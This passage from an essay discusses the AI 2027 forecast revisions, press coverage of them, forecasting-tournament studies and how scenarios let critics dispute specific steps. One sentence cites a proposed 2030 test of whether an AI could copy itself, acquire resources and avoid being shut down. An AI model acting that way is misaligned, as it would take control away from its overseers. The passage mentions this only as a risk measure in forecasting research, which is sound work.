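A note in the corner of the model's website explained that the default dates used Lifland's inputs. Journalists missed or ignored it, and the team later changed the default to Kokotajlo's. The team had also added a note to the top of the scenario on 22 November 2025, about six weeks before the Guardian's article, explaining that 2027 was the modal year and the medians were later. This second note helped less than one might have hoped. A short table at the top, with each author's mode and median before and after every revision, would have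 been harder to misread.

### Did the coverage make revising costly?

The 2027 date probably hurt the authors' reputation somewhat. Sheridan wrote that they were "going back on their predictions". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) described Kokotajlo as a "Leading AI Doomsayer" who was rethinking the date of humanity's end. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was angry at having been misled.

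Marcus also concluded that AGI was not coming in Donald Trump's second term "and never was". This doesn't follow from the revision, because a forecaster whose median is around 2030 can still think there is a substantial chance of AGI before Trump's term ends in January 2029. By November 2026 the team thought AGI might well arrive before 2028.

But harm to the authors' reputation isn't evidence that they withheld anything. To show that, a critic would need a private forecast that differed from the published one, or a delay that the authors couldn't otherwise explain. Neither has come to light. The August 2026 update was late, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* attributed the delay to other publications and the time it took to change the model.

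The order of events also makes the question hard to answer. Kokotajlo and Lifland had made nearly all their moves toward later dates before the January articles appeared. The articles mocked those moves, but every major update since then has moved their dates earlier. Nobody knows whether the two would be slower to push their dates back a second time.

AI Futures Project seems to have had the criticism in mind. Its April update, which also announced a tentative plan for quarterly revisions, was subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" A regular schedule should make each revision easier to publish, because readers come to expect one and would notice if it were missing.

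Lifland and colleagues still put years in their titles. Their November update had 2027 in its title, although the post gave probabilities. Their July 2026 essay, *AI 2040*, is named for the year to which it proposes delaying superintelligence. A reader who took both titles as forecasts would wrongly think the group had moved its prediction by 13 years.

Journalists can also present a shorter forecast as a confession. Nine days after the November update, the news site Defense One covered the prospect of superintelligent AI arriving within about a year in *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), which led with an admission of error. If forecasters get this treatment whether they move their dates earlier or later, the safest course for their reputation is to leave their forecasts unchanged.

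### Do stories or arguments move forecasts?

No experiment seems to have measured whether reading *AI 2027* changes anyone's forecast. Trends in published forecasts can't show this either, because forecasts were already changing before the scenario was published. Between two earlier surveys taken a year apart, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years closer, according to Sarma and colleagues.

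The related experiments found different results. In Newby-Clark and colleagues' study of tax returns, readers moved their predictions a long way toward whichever story they read, but they knew almost nothing else about the person whose return they were predicting. People who forecast AI usually have views already and have heard most of the arguments.

Two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute suggest that forecasters are hard to persuade. In 2022 the institute ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another over several months. Some were experts, and the rest were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

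The institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI risk to work on the disagreement for eight weeks. The worried group finished with a median forecast of a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical group with 0.12%. Neither had moved much toward the other. The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap.

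A scenario might still have affected these people. They exchanged arguments and evidence, not a single vivid story, and Bolton's experiments suggest that stories and lists of reasons work differently. They were also forecasting catastrophe rather than dates, and someone could move their date for AGI by ten years without changing their view of whether it will kill everyone.

*The As-If Machine* (2026) tested stories in two studies, in which people worked with an AI to write personalised scenarios about the consequences of a policy. The scenarios made distant risks feel closer, but their effect on people's attitudes was less consistent. Many readers of *AI 2027* may likewise have found superhuman AI easier to picture without deciding that it was more likely. The studies can't confirm this, because they didn't collect forecasts about AI.

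Data can change forecasters' minds quickly. METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic contained no story, yet Mowshowitz describes many people reconsidering their timelines within two weeks of it. Comparing this with the institute's studies isn't fair, because the people who revised their timelines were the ones who made news. METR had also found something surprising, while the debaters mostly had old arguments. Still, the response to the report suggests that forecasters who resist persuasion may respond to a measurement.

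A direct test of *AI 2027* would be fairly easy to run. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) surveyed people's views, gave them a packet of reading and surveyed them again. One packet contained articles about severe risks from AI, to check whether a single reading session could shift opinions at all. A researcher could do the same with forecasters, asking for their probabilities of AGI by several deadlines and randomly assigning what they read:

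- the scenario
- a plain list of its milestones and dates
- an equally detailed story in which progress is slow
- something unrelated

The difference between the scenario group and the list group would measure the effect of the narrative. Asking everyone again three months later would show whether the effect lasted.

### Naming the step

The best argument that readers benefit is that a concrete story lets critics name the step they reject. Marcus called parts of *AI 2027* "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", which is too vague to guide a revision. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert quoted in the Guardian, made two more specific claims that someone could check. He said that AI would need many more practical skills for such a scenario to happen, and that inertia in the real world would delay complete societal change.

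Participants in *The As-If Machine* also disputed specific parts of a story. Some accepted that a patient might wait a long time for a specialist but rejected the story's claim that science funding was the cause. Others found a 14-month wait implausible in any scenario. Readers could not make either objection to a general warning about cuts to science.

The clearest example about AI is *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026). Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings but objected to how the *AI 2027* team used them. METR had measured how much AI was speeding up AI research. To forecast from this that AI would beat top experts at nearly everything, the team also had to assume that a superhuman AI researcher would soon master other fields. METR's report contains no evidence on that assumption, which many sceptics dispute because progress in other fields may depend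 on data that takes time to collect.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on that step. Suppose two readers both raise their probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 from 30% to 70% after METR's report. They disagree about how likely it is that such a system would lead to AI that beats top experts by the end of the year:

| Reader | Chance of the second step, given the first | Chance of both before the report | Chance of both after it |
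|---|---|---|---|
| Believer | 70% | 21% | 49% |
| Sceptic | 10% | 3% | 7% |

The same report shifts the believer's estimate by 28 percentage points and the sceptic's by 4, and neither has updated wrongly. Without the separate steps, the believer would probably accuse the sceptic of ignoring the evidence, and the sceptic would accuse the believer of panicking.

But Tadepalli was criticising the November forecast, a set of defined milestones and probabilities, rather than the story. A plain list of steps might therefore be nearly as useful to critics, with less risk that readers get carried away. The story's advantage may be that it gets people to look at the steps at all. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told The Independent that he disagreed with the scenario's timeline but thought it had started important discussions about reducing the risks.

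Officials can also use a scenario's steps without trusting its date. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments decide in advance which observable events should make them reconsider their plans, such as AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, or AI that has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Officials who watch for those events don't need to know whether the latest median forecast is 2028 or 2031, so a headline that gets the year wrong won't mislead them.
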